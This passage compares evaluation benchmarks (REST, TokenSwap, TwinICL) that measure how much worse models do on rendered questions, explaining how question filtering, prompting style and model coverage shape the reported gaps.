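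The measured gap also depends on the choice of questions and prompts. REST leaves out questions that the model misread, which makes its gaps smaller. TokenSwap keeps only questions that depend on the replaced words, which makes its gaps larger. REST also has models reason step by step, whereas TokenSwap's standard prompt has them answer with only a letter. Sun and colleagues found that models skip steps when they answer rendered questions, so prompting for those steps may narrow the gap.

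These tests therefore measure several different gaps. A model may have almost no gap on clean printed text but a large one on diagrams or sequences of shapes, and an average across tests would not show that difference.

The newest proprietary models tested on TokenSwap are Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and TwinICL tests GPT-5.4 on five tasks. Neither covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4, so their results can't show whether the gap has narrowed further in those models.
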